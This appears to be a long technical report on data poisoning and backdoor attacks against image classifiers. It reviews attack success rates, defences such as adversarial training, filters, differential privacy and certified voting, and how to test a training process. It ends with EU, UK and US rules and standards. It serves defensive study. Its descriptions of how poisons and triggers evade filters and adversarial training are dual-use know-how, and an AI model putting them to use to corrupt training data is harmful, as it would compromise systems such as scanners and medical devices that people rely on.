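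The errors also followed the pattern the features explanation predicts. When Fowl and colleagues altered images of dogs so that the first network classified them as cats, but kept the label "dog", the new network classified clean images of cats as dogs. When they gave the poisons the labels the first network had assigned, the new network's accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. A developer can't use this relabelling as a defence, because it requires the attacker's network or another one trained on clean data.

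On ImageNet, a version that pushed each class towards one chosen wrong class cut accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%. The researchers suggest that social media companies could alter users' pictures in this way to stop others from training on them. In a face-recognition test, they altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

This would be much less useful as an attack on a luggage scanner, because the attacker has to control nearly all the data and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the damage at once. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images were clean, accuracy recovered to 85.34%, slightly better than the 82.30% from training on the clean tenth alone. Still, the experiment shows that a network can learn the wrong thing from a correctly labeled image.

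### Adversarial training as a defence against poison

Adversarial training is the best-known defence against evasion. At each training step, a program changes the current batch of images to raise the network's loss as much as possible within a perturbation bound, and the network trains on the changed images with their correct labels. The poisons in the previous experiment were fixed, so the network only had to fit those exact images. In adversarial training, the changes adapt to the network as it learns, so it must learn to classify every image within the bound correctly. The method has held up better than most defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how to get round seven of the nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year.

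Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved a result that suggests it should also work against poisons designed to ruin a network's overall accuracy:

R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂)

Here D is the original data, D̂ is the poisoned data, and f is the network. R_nat is the average loss on unaltered images, and R_adv is the average of the highest loss within a distance ε of each image. If the attacker moved every image by at most ε, each original image lies within ε of its poisoned version, so the highest loss around the poisoned version is at least the loss on the original. Reducing R_adv on the poisoned data therefore lowers an upper bound on the average loss on the original data, which is the loss that matters to the developer.

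Tao and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defense against poisoning on CIFAR-10, using six attacks that left the labels correct and had a perturbation bound of 8. With normal training, the attacks cut accuracy from 94.62% to between 9.40% and 61.35%. With adversarial training, accuracy was 83–87% under every attack. Training with random noise hardly helped. One attack added the same random pattern to every image in a class, which took about six seconds. It reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to 10.12%, and adversarial training raised this to 84.57%.

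The main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on unpoisoned data. On clean images it reached only 85.18%, more than nine percentage points below normal training. Fowl and colleagues found a similar recovery, to 83.01%, when they used adversarial training against their own poisons. They warn that the loss of accuracy can be much larger on ImageNet, where adversarial training lowered one network's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%.

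The theorem also gives little protection against a targeted attack, because it limits only the average loss.

In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), Tao, Feng and colleagues describe a gap they later found in their own defence. Poisoned data can leave an adversarially trained network accurate on normal images but vulnerable to the adversarial examples it was trained to resist. The attacker strengthens fragile patterns that already indicate the correct class, so that the network relies on them too much.

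Suppose a fragile feature has an average value of 0.01 in the direction of the correct class, and the attacker adds 0.02, raising the average to 0.03 in the training data. Adversarial training with a bound of 0.02 can lower this only to 0.01, so the feature still seems useful and the network relies on it. In later, clean images, the feature averages only 0.01, and a change of 0.02 reverses it. In this simple model, the developer would have to train with a bound of 0.03 to make the network ignore the feature. Tao and colleagues proved that doubling the bound is always sufficient, because the poisoning and the later adversarial change can each move an image by at most one bound. In practice they recommend 1.5 to 1.75 times the usual bound. The analysis mostly assumes that the attacker can alter the whole training set.

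### Practising against targeted poisons

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to defend against targeted poisoning by training the network against poisons instead of adversarial examples. The program splits each batch at random, using about three quarters of the images as base images and the rest as targets. It then runs a short poisoning attack, with five steps of gradient matching in the main version, to find changes to the base images that would make the network misclassify the targets. The network then trains on all the images with their correct labels. The developer doesn't need to know the attacker's real target or have any clean data.

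The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, usually over 20 trials. Where possible, the attacker knew about the defence and prepared the poisons on a network trained in the same way.

| Attack | What the victim trained | No defence | Trained against the same attack | Trained against gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
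| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Feature collision | Last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |

The last column matters most because a developer won't know which attack to expect. Training against gradient matching protected the network from the other attacks about as well as training against those attacks did. However, with only 20 trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 14% even when the measured rate is 0%.

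Plots of the feature space suggest that the defence works because the defended network treats a poison as a mislabelled member of the target's class, and so doesn't move the target to fit the poison.

Ordinary adversarial training also stopped most targeted attacks, but it reduced accuracy more than the new method did. Against Bullseye Polytope with only the last layer retrained, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and the model's accuracy from 91.97% to 77.80%. The new method cut success to 10% and accuracy to 88.64%. Both methods took about 40 minutes to train instead of eight. Two filters stopped this attack with almost no loss of accuracy.

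### Does passing one test say anything about the other?

Networks trained normally on clean data are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so failing an evasion test is not a sign of poisoning. A poisoned network can also pass the test and still misclassify an unaltered input as the attacker intended. An evasion test could, however, catch the attack that Tao and colleagues described in 2022, because that attack weakens the network's resistance to altered inputs in general.

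A network that does better on an evasion test may be easier to poison with a backdoor. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one with adversarial training. The poisons were correctly labelled images with a small sticker in one corner. MNIST, the first dataset in the table, consists of handwritten digits.

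| Data | Training | Normal accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues report poisoning 5% of the training examples, all from one class. This can hardly mean 5% of the full training set for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, cutting the poisoned share to 1% lowered the backdoor's success rate to 15.2% with normal training, but only to 88.9% with adversarial training.

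Even proven resistance to altered inputs did not protect against the backdoor. Weng and colleagues trained another MNIST network with a method that proves, for a given image, that no change within a set bound can alter the answer. The proof covered 84.1% of the test images. The backdoor worked 92.4% of the time on this network, compared with 36.3% on a normally trained one. The proof covers only changes within its bound, and a sticker can change a few pixels by much more.

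Weng and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the kinds of features that networks use. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, so it relies more on conspicuous ones, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. The NeurIPS (2020) review of the paper recommended presenting the finding more narrowly, as a difference in which features networks learn. But this explanation can't be complete, because a subtler trigger, which only removed the blue from a small area, also became more effective on CIFAR-10, with its effectiveness rising from 33.5% to 72.4%.

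Later work found that the trade-off depends on the type of adversarial training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the size and kind of change that the network trained against. With a small clean-label patch in 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, they confirmed that training against larger pixel changes at first made the backdoor stronger. When the changes were bounded at 12, the backdoor worked every time. At a bound of 16 it almost never worked, but normal accuracy had fallen to about 70%.

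Shifting the positions of pixels during training worked much better against the patch than changing their values. It cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 3%, with an accuracy of 84%. It did not stop a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, but training against pixel-value changes of at most 4 cut that trigger's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%. Each kind of training works best when it distorts the trigger, but the developer doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

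Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of training. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%. Only one of the seven used clean labels, and its success rate fell from 88.64% to 0.18%. The network's average accuracy also fell, from 94.41% to 81.60%. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still describes the trade-off as the general observation of this research, though it says only that resistance to certain adversarial attacks "may" make a network easier to backdoor. The combined training seems to avoid that trade-off, but a luggage scanner that lost 13 percentage points of accuracy would probably make far more mistakes on ordinary bags than a smuggler could cause.

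## Filters, robust training and proofs against poisoning

Adversarial training stopped many of the attacks in the previous section, but it often reduced accuracy by around ten percentage points. A developer can also try to remove the poisons before training, or use a training method that limits the influence of any single example. A few methods provably prevent a limited amount of poison from changing an answer, but so far only for small models or with major drawbacks.

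### Comparing each image with its neighbours

Peri and colleagues designed their filter, Deep k-NN, to catch poisons whose labels don't match those of their neighbours in feature space. For each training image, the filter finds the k nearest images in that space. If the training image's label is not the most common one among them, the filter removes it from the training set.

The result depends on k. Suppose five poisons labelled "dog" lie close together among images of fish. With k = 3, the nearest neighbours of each poison may all be other poisons, so the filter keeps all five. With k = 11, at most four of the neighbours are poisons and at least seven are fish, so the filter removes all five. To be safe, k should be more than twice the number of poisons, but the developer doesn't know that number. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class.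 With much larger values, the filter discards too many clean images.

In a CIFAR-10 test with k = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images (about 300). In a test against the Convex Polytope attack with 500 training images, it removed all 510 poisons (102 sets of five) and 4.3% of the clean images. No attack succeeded after filtering. A simpler filter, which removes the images farthest from the centre of their class, removed 509 of the Convex Polytope poisons but only 395 of the feature-collision ones.

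These results depend on a trustworthy feature space. Peri and colleagues took theirs from a network they had trained on clean data. A developer who adapts a trusted public network has such a feature space, but someone who trains from scratch on data of doubtful origin may not.

The filter also works poorly when classes differ in size, as they would for a luggage scanner, because dangerous bags are rare. If the training set has only 1,000 scans of unsafe bags and k is 5,000, at least 4,001 neighbours of every unsafe bag are safe ones, so the filter would discard all the unsafe scans. Peri and colleagues suggest copying images in the smaller classes until all classes are the same size. In their tests, this made the filter almost perfect again, even when the target's class was much smaller than the others.

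### Poisons that don't collide

Deep k-NN works only if the poisons lie among images with a different label, and gradient matching doesn't need to place them there. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons' distances in feature space resembled those of clean images, and that filters detected the poisons little better than guessing would.

Han and colleagues later counted the images that several filters removed from poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Deep k-NN found only 19–56 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, depending on the perturbation bound. It also found 34–115 of 500 feature-collision poisons, far below the rate in the original test. The tighter bounds probably kept many of these poisons from reaching the target's features, since the attack rarely succeeded. The filter also removed about 187 clean images in every setting, which suggests it kept flagging the same naturally unusual images.

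### What two known poisons add

SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues propose, starts from a small set of images that an expert has checked. The standard set has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on separate data, CIFAR-100, turns every image into a list of 256 numbers. The program then gives each unchecked image i the score

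score(i) = Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ)

Both sums run over the checked images. The similarity sᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ is a constant that the network learns during training. The score is the weighted share of poisons among the checked images, with much more weight on the most similar ones. The filter removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

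For example, suppose τ is 13, close to one of the values in the paper. If an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images, its score is 0.83 and the filter removes it. If its similarity to the poisons is only 0.7, its score is 0.27 and the filter keeps it.

The table shows results for gradient matching with 500 poisons and a bound of 16, averaged over 20 poisoned datasets. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and EPIC drops images whose gradients differ from those of the other images.

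| Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 949 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5% | 87.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% | 89.9% |

SAGE found by far the most poisons. EPIC discarded 40% of the training set but found only 60 poisons, whereas discarding the same number of images at random would have removed about 200.

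The attack success rates are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN removed only 225 images and left more than 90% of the poisons in place, yet accuracy fell by almost five percentage points and the attack nearly stopped working. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so the unfiltered networks may have been trained differently from the filtered ones, and a change in training can weaken an attack by itself. The attack succeeded in 5% of trials with SAGE and 10% with Deep k-NN, a difference of one trial out of 20.

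The evidence is clearer for transfer learning, where accuracy barely changed. The Bullseye Polytope attack with a bound of 8 succeeded every time without a filter, 20% of the time after Deep k-NN filtering and never after SAGE filtering. SAGE removed all 500 poisons along with 347 clean images, and accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points.

SAGE did less well on other data and attacks. On TinyImageNet it found 126 of 250 poisons, and Bullseye Polytope's success fell from 30% to 10%. SAGE cut the success of the Narcissus backdoor from 91% to 13%, but three other clean-label backdoors still worked 27–46% of the time. The filter also wrongly removed 1,500–2,200 images when Han and colleagues picked its clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class.

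The main difficulty is finding the two confirmed poisons. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, an expert checking images at random has to examine about 200 on average to come across two. With 50 poisons in 50,000 images, the average is about 2,000. The expert also has to recognise them, and the professional annotators mentioned earlier missed most poisons of this kind. Confirmed poisons are easier to get after an incident, when investigators know which input the network got wrong. SAGE is therefore less useful before deployment than its detection rates suggest.

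### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Developers can also leave the poisons in and limit what they do. Differential privacy is a way to protect the people whose data a model uses, by making sure that no single example has much effect on the result. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two training sets A and B that differ in one example and any set S of possible outcomes,

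P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. In the usual version for neural networks, the program calculates a separate gradient for each example in a batch and clips any that exceeds a fixed length, shortening it to that length. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights. If the limit is 1 and a poison's gradient has length 5, clipping reduces the poison's effect on the weights to a fifth of what it would have been, and the noise hides part of the remaining effect.

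The definition also limits what a few poisons can achieve. Suppose δ is 0, ε is 0.1, and a network trained on clean data would classify the attacker's bag as safe 1% of the time. Ten poisons can multiply this chance by at most e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7. For 500 poisons the factor is e^50, which is too large to be a useful limit. Against a typical laboratory attack, the developer therefore has to rely on measured results.

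Differentially private training performed poorly against gradient matching when Geiping and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16. Pushing the attack's success below 15% took so much noise that validation accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. With less noise, accuracy fell less, but the attack remained largely intact. They still called strong differential privacy the only defence then available that could partly reduce the attack's effect, and noted that private training is even harder on ImageNet.

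### Distorting the training images

Data augmentation changes training images at random so that a network doesn't depend on incidental details. The usual crops and flips can disrupt a poison, because its pixel changes have to work together. But the gradient-matching tests described earlier showed that crops and flips offer little protection once the attacker simulates them while making the poisons, which takes no extra computation.

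Stronger augmentation mixes images. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. If a poisoned image makes up 70% of a blend, a pixel change of 8 shrinks to 5.6, and the other image covers part of the poison's pattern. Borgnia and colleagues reported in 2020 and 2021 that such methods protected networks against both targeted poisoning and backdoors without lowering normal accuracy.

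That makes strong augmentation the easiest of these defences to adopt, and most developers could add it in an afternoon. It should not be the only safeguard, however, because an attacker can simulate blending as easily as cropping.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Filters and training methods can fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. A certificate covers every attack within a stated limit, including unknown ones. Deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, is the easiest kind to follow:

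1. The developer splits the training data into 250 parts by a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself. The rule could use a hash of the file, so that adding one image doesn't move any other image to a different part.
2. The developer trains one model on each part, with a fixed random seed so that the same data always gives the same model.
3. All 250 models classify each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

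An inserted poison ends up in one part, so it can affect one model and change at most one vote. Suppose that 180 models call a bag unsafe, 50 call it safe, and 20 choose some other class. Each poison can at best turn an "unsafe" vote into a "safe" one, which narrows the lead by two. After 64 insertions the vote is still at least 116 to 114. A 65th could produce a tie. In general, the answer can't change as long as

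v₁ − m > v₂ + m

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up and m is the number of insertions. The proof holds whatever the poisons look like and whatever labels they have.

Altering an existing image counts as two changes under this rule, because the altered file has a different hash and may move from one part to another, which affects two models. The same vote therefore guarantees the answer against only 32 altered images.

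The drawback is that each model trains on very little data. With CIFAR-10, each of the 250 models would train on 200 pictures. Even if all 250 models agreed, the certificate would cover only 124 insertions, while many of the attacks described earlier used 500 poisons. Covering 500 insertions takes at least 1,001 models in full agreement, each trained on about 50 pictures, or five per class. The problem is smaller for a company with a million scans, which could train each of 1,001 models on about 1,000 scans.

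The operator of a luggage scanner could also use the votes after deployment. A bag whose top label leads by 130 votes could pass automatically, and one with a narrow lead could go to a human inspector. Every bag would then need 250 classifications instead of one.

### Following every possible training run

Other certificates apply to a single model. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) calculate lower and upper limits for every weight in a network that hold for any poisoning within the stated bounds. At each training step, a program works out the range of gradients that a poisoned batch could produce and widens the limits accordingly. If a weight starts at 1, the step size is 0.1 and the gradient lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the new weight lies between 0.94 and 0.98. The next gradient depends on this range as well as on the poisons, so the limits tend to spread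 during training. After training, a prediction is certified if the same class has the highest score for every combination of weights within the limits.

Training with this calculation usually takes less than twice as long. However, the calculation assumes the worst case for each weight separately, although no single set of poisons could cause all these worst cases at once. The limits therefore become too wide to be useful for larger networks or longer training.

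In the most relevant test, Sosnin and colleagues pretrained a small network with two convolutional layers to resist small pixel changes, then retrained only its last layer to separate normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. Each batch had 6,000 scans. When the attacker could change about 500 of them by up to 0.02 per pixel, without changing the labels, the guaranteed accuracy was roughly the network's accuracy before retraining. With larger changes it was lower. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.02 is about 5 on the 0–255 scale, somewhat less than the usual bound of 8.

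They also compared their certificates with deep partition aggregation on handwritten digits, for attacks that change only labels. Deep partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees in every case, but its vote needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while the weight limits took a few seconds.

### Finding the exact worst case

The weight limits are sound, meaning they never give a false guarantee, but they are not complete, meaning they can miss a guarantee that exists. A failed certificate may therefore mean only that the calculation was too cautious.

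*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method for calculating exactly how much damage poisoning can do in ordinary training with a fixed seed and a fixed order of examples. The method combines the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test into one large optimisation problem. Some of the variables are whole numbers, such as a 1 or a 0 for whether the attacker changes a given example. A solver searches for both the most harmful attack and a limit on the damage any attack can do. When the damage from the worst attack found equals that limit, the developer knows exactly how much damage is possible.

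The tests used models with a single linear layer and training sets of 80, 100 and 320 examples. On the set of 100, with an hour for each problem, the solver could prove the exact worst case only when fewer than six labels were changed. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible attacks. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four examples from 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For larger attacks, the solver still produced a valid but inexact limit on the worst case. Earlier methods that track limits on the weights could not guarantee any accuracy on these small datasets.

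None of the three tests was limited to clean-label changes. One let the attacker replace whole examples, which includes clean-label poisoning, and the other two changed labels.

### Random samples with noise

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also use voting, but they train each model on a small random sample of the data instead of a fixed part, and add random noise to the images. They use an f-divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to bound how far the poisons can shift the distribution of noisy samples, and therefore the vote.

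Suppose that 1% of the training images are poisoned and each model trains on 100 randomly drawn images. About 63% of the models then see at least one poison. An earlier method assumed that the attacker controlled the votes of all those models, so it could not guarantee any answer, however large its lead. Adding noise makes a poisoned image hard to distinguish from its clean version. If the size of the attacker's change to an image (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) equals the standard deviation of the noise, a simple version of the calculation shows that the poisons can shift at most 29% of the vote. An answer that leads by 80% to 10% is then safe.

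Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Their best result against a clean-label backdoor was on a task with only two digits, 1 and 7. With 2% of the training images poisoned, they could guarantee the correct answer for over 45% of the test images. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could not guarantee the answer for any test image, even with only 0.5% of the training images poisoned. Rose and Oprea's guarantees are statistical, with 99.9% confidence, because they rest on a sample of models.

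The allowed changes were small, at most 0.5 overall per image in the CIFAR-10 backdoor tests. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by the usual 8 out of 255 makes an overall change of about 1.7, so these certificates don't cover the standard attacks. On handwritten digits, knowing that the changes were limited gave almost no benefit at an overall change of 2.

All of these certificates are still hard to apply to deployed systems. A malware detector or face recogniser may have millions of weights and train for many passes over its data. The exact method handles a few dozen weights at most, the weight limits work best when only the last layers change, and the voting methods need hundreds or thousands of models. A developer who retrains the last layer of a trusted network could use some of them today. For a large network trained from scratch, voting is the only realistic choice,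 and it usually lowers accuracy.

### Testing a training process

Since proofs are rarely available, a developer who wants evidence about poisoning has to attack the training process. The developer picks some targets, such as scans of prohibited items that the network has never seen, and makes poisons for them with the strongest known attacks. The developer then adds the poisons to a copy of the training data, trains a network on it in the usual way, checks the network's answer for each target and discards the network. This test measures how easily someone could poison the process, but it can't show whether the real data already contains poison.

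Geiping and colleagues used a design that a developer could copy. They drew ten random combinations of target and wrong class, made one poisoned dataset for each, and trained eight new networks on every dataset. Several networks per dataset are necessary because the same poisons can work with one random seed and fail with another. They also tuned their attack on one set of targets and tested it on a different set, and a developer should do the same when tuning a defence. Adding the inputs that seem easiest to poison to the random draw would make the test stricter.

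Testing ten targets is enough to expose a serious weakness but not to rule one out. If all ten attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 different targets with no successful attacks, and repeated training runs on the same target don't count towards the 300. If each training run takes a day, one run per target takes 300 machine-days. Planting poisons for many targets in the same dataset would save time, but it can make the process look safer than it is, because gradient matching became much weaker when several targets shared a poison budget.

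The test also has to include attackers who know the defence. Crops and flips looked like a good defence until the attacker simulated them. Koh and colleagues showed in 2018 that attackers can get past filters for unusual data by placing poisons close together. Han and colleagues describe two such attacks on SAGE but have not tried them. In one, the attack program penalises poisons that resemble known ones. The other makes the poisons differ more from one another, which might make each less effective.

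| Part of the test | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Making the poisons | Less than four GPU-hours per ImageNet target with gradient matching |
| Retraining | 80 training runs for ten targets and eight seeds |
| Checking a filter | With SAGE, 30 minutes of preparation and four minutes per 50,000 images, plus an expert's time |
| Adaptive attacks | New poisons and another full set of training runs for each defence, plus a specialist to design the attack |
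| Certificate by vote | 250 or more models, and as many classifications for every input |

For a small network or a retrained last layer, the whole programme could be completed in a few days on one machine. For a large network trained from scratch, retraining takes most of the computing time, and a developer may be able to test only a handful of targets. Testing a smaller network on part of the data would be faster, but the result might not carry over to the full network, since the success of these attacks varies so much with the network's design and the size of the training set.

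## What laws and standards require before deployment

Attacking one's own training process takes time and money, so many developers will do it only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring this. It explicitly requires some developers to address data poisoning, but that duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the standard that would define an adequate test is still a draft.

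### Two duties in the EU AI Act

The Act reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or serve as safety components in certain products. These requirements fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

Article 15's security rules require high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack. These include data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, and adversarial examples, so a provider who addresses only adversarial examples has not covered the whole list.

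Article 15 requires measures against poisoning only "where appropriate", so a company that collects and stores all its own data could claim that poisoning is not a realistic risk. The article also doesn't specifically require a test. A general duty to test comes from Article 9, on risk management, which requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. Together, the two articles probably oblige a provider with a real poisoning risk to test its protection, but neither specifies the attack, the amount of poison or the pass mark.

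According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must manage their training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes "data collection processes and the origin of data", as well as labelling and cleaning. The data must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors".

Clean-label poison could easily pass a check for errors because its labels are correct. Article 10 of the EU AI Act also requires measures to detect and prevent bias, but it has no equivalent requirement for tampering. Its requirement about the origin of data is the most useful against poisoning, although a provider could meet it with a written description of its suppliers and no technical check that the files are unchanged.

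### Which systems, and from when

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law's text on EUR-Lex, they were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

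The four kinds of system below show how uneven the coverage is:

| System | Main EU rules | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at a distance | AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in a medical device | AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | 2 August 2028 |
| Airport luggage scanner | Aviation security rules, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account | No fixed date |
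| Antivirus software | Cyber Resilience Act | End of 2027 |

The luggage scanner has the weakest link to Article 15. The Act leaves civil aviation, like cars and railways, largely to sector-specific laws. Under the amendment to the aviation security law, given on the European Commission's *Article 102* page, new technical rules for security equipment that uses AI must take the high-risk requirements "into account". The amendment has applied since 27 July 2026, but it binds the officials who write the rules, not the scanner's maker. Until they write such rules, the maker has no direct duty under the AI Act to protect the scanner against poisoning.

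The high-risk list also leaves a gap in face recognition. It covers remote identification, meaning identification without the person's active involvement, but excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. A system that unlocks an office door when an employee stops and looks into a camera may well fall outside the list, even though the sunglasses attack described earlier targeted that kind of system.

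A malware detector is usually not a high-risk system under the AI Act, but it is a digital product under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets general security goals for hardware and software. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) reports that the drafts cover antivirus software among other products. If a high-risk AI system meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, regulators treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. This doesn't necessarily let manufacturers avoid the duty to address data poisoning, because a recital in the AI Act says their risk assessment should consider it. But recitals only guide interpretation, and the effect of this one will depend largely on how closely anyone checks the assessment.

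Older systems get more time, and some may never have to comply. If a company sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The amending law does not settle whether retraining counts as a design change. A company that retrains the same network every month on new data could argue that the design is the same, although each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data.

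### A draft standard with its own poisoning test

Companies usually show that they comply with EU product law by following a harmonised standard. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a product that follows it meets the matching part of the law. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the European Commission announced the first such standard for the AI Act on 19 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that this standard covers the quality management systems required by Article 17, so following it does not create a presumption that a system meets the Act's requirements on poisoning.

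The standard for Article 15(5) is *prEN 18282*, a May 2026 draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The German standards institute, DIN, took public comments on it until 15 July, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027 (DIN, 2026). Even after publication, the standard will give no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it.

The draft defines data poisoning as the manipulation of data used to train a model, whether or not the labels change, so the definition includes clean-label attacks. It has separate parts on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning. It also treats "poisoning resistance testing" and adversarial testing as different tests, a distinction missing from most discussions of robust networks.

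The clause on the poisoning test is less detailed, however. It takes up less than a page and has no subdivisions, while the clause on adversarial testing has four, including one on what the tester should assume the attacker knows. That assumption matters at least as much for poisoning, as the benchmark results for known and unknown networks showed, so a provider free to choose the assumption could make the same product look weak or strong.

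The draft also lets providers use other measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if they justify this in their technical documentation. An exception like this is hard to avoid because proofs of resistance to poisoning don't yet work for large networks. But it means two providers could both comply after very different amounts of testing.

Another European body, the telecommunications institute ETSI, has already published a broader standard. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes it as a baseline of 13 principles for systems that use deep neural networks, addressing risks that include data poisoning. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a UK government code of practice, and the method for assessing whether a company conforms was still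 in development when the standard came out.

The UK code is voluntary, but it is unusually specific about public data. It recommends that developers record where and when they obtained such data, including the web address of each page. The stated reason is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. With those records, they can at least check whether a source later found to be poisoned was in their training set.

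### American guidance puts the data first

US guidance is mostly voluntary and focuses on the data. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2, 2025 edition) defines terms but doesn't require testing. It sorts poisoning attacks mainly by their aim, such as lowering overall accuracy, causing errors on chosen targets or planting a backdoor. It treats clean-label poisoning as a limit on what the attacker controls rather than as a separate category, because any of these attacks can use clean labels.

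A developer who turns the taxonomy into a checklist could flip some labels at random, show that a filter finds them, and check off data poisoning without having tried a clean-label attack.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is advice for government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The agencies recommend three main controls over training data:

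- Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since.
- Cryptographic hashes reveal whether a file has changed since someone calculated its hash.
- Digital signatures show that a particular person or organisation approved a version of the data.

The guidance also covers the expired web addresses and short-lived Wikipedia edits described earlier. It recommends looking for anomalies in the data before training, but devotes much more space to protecting files than to measuring how a network trained on poisoned files would behave.

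### Medical devices

Regulators can demand more of medical devices because they control access to the market. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists these devices among the products directly subject to the Act's full high-risk requirements. But by August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit these requirements because product law already gives equal or better protection. Article 15 is one of the requirements it may limit, so a device maker's duty to deal with poisoning could move into medical device law a year before the AI Act's version first applies.

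In the United States, makers of many connected medical devices must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about cybersecurity before selling them. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that lists data poisoning among the threats makers should consider in their applications. It also recommends that makers describe how they collected and labelled their data and kept the test data independent of the training data. Such guidance is not binding, but makers who ignore it may face questions and delays.

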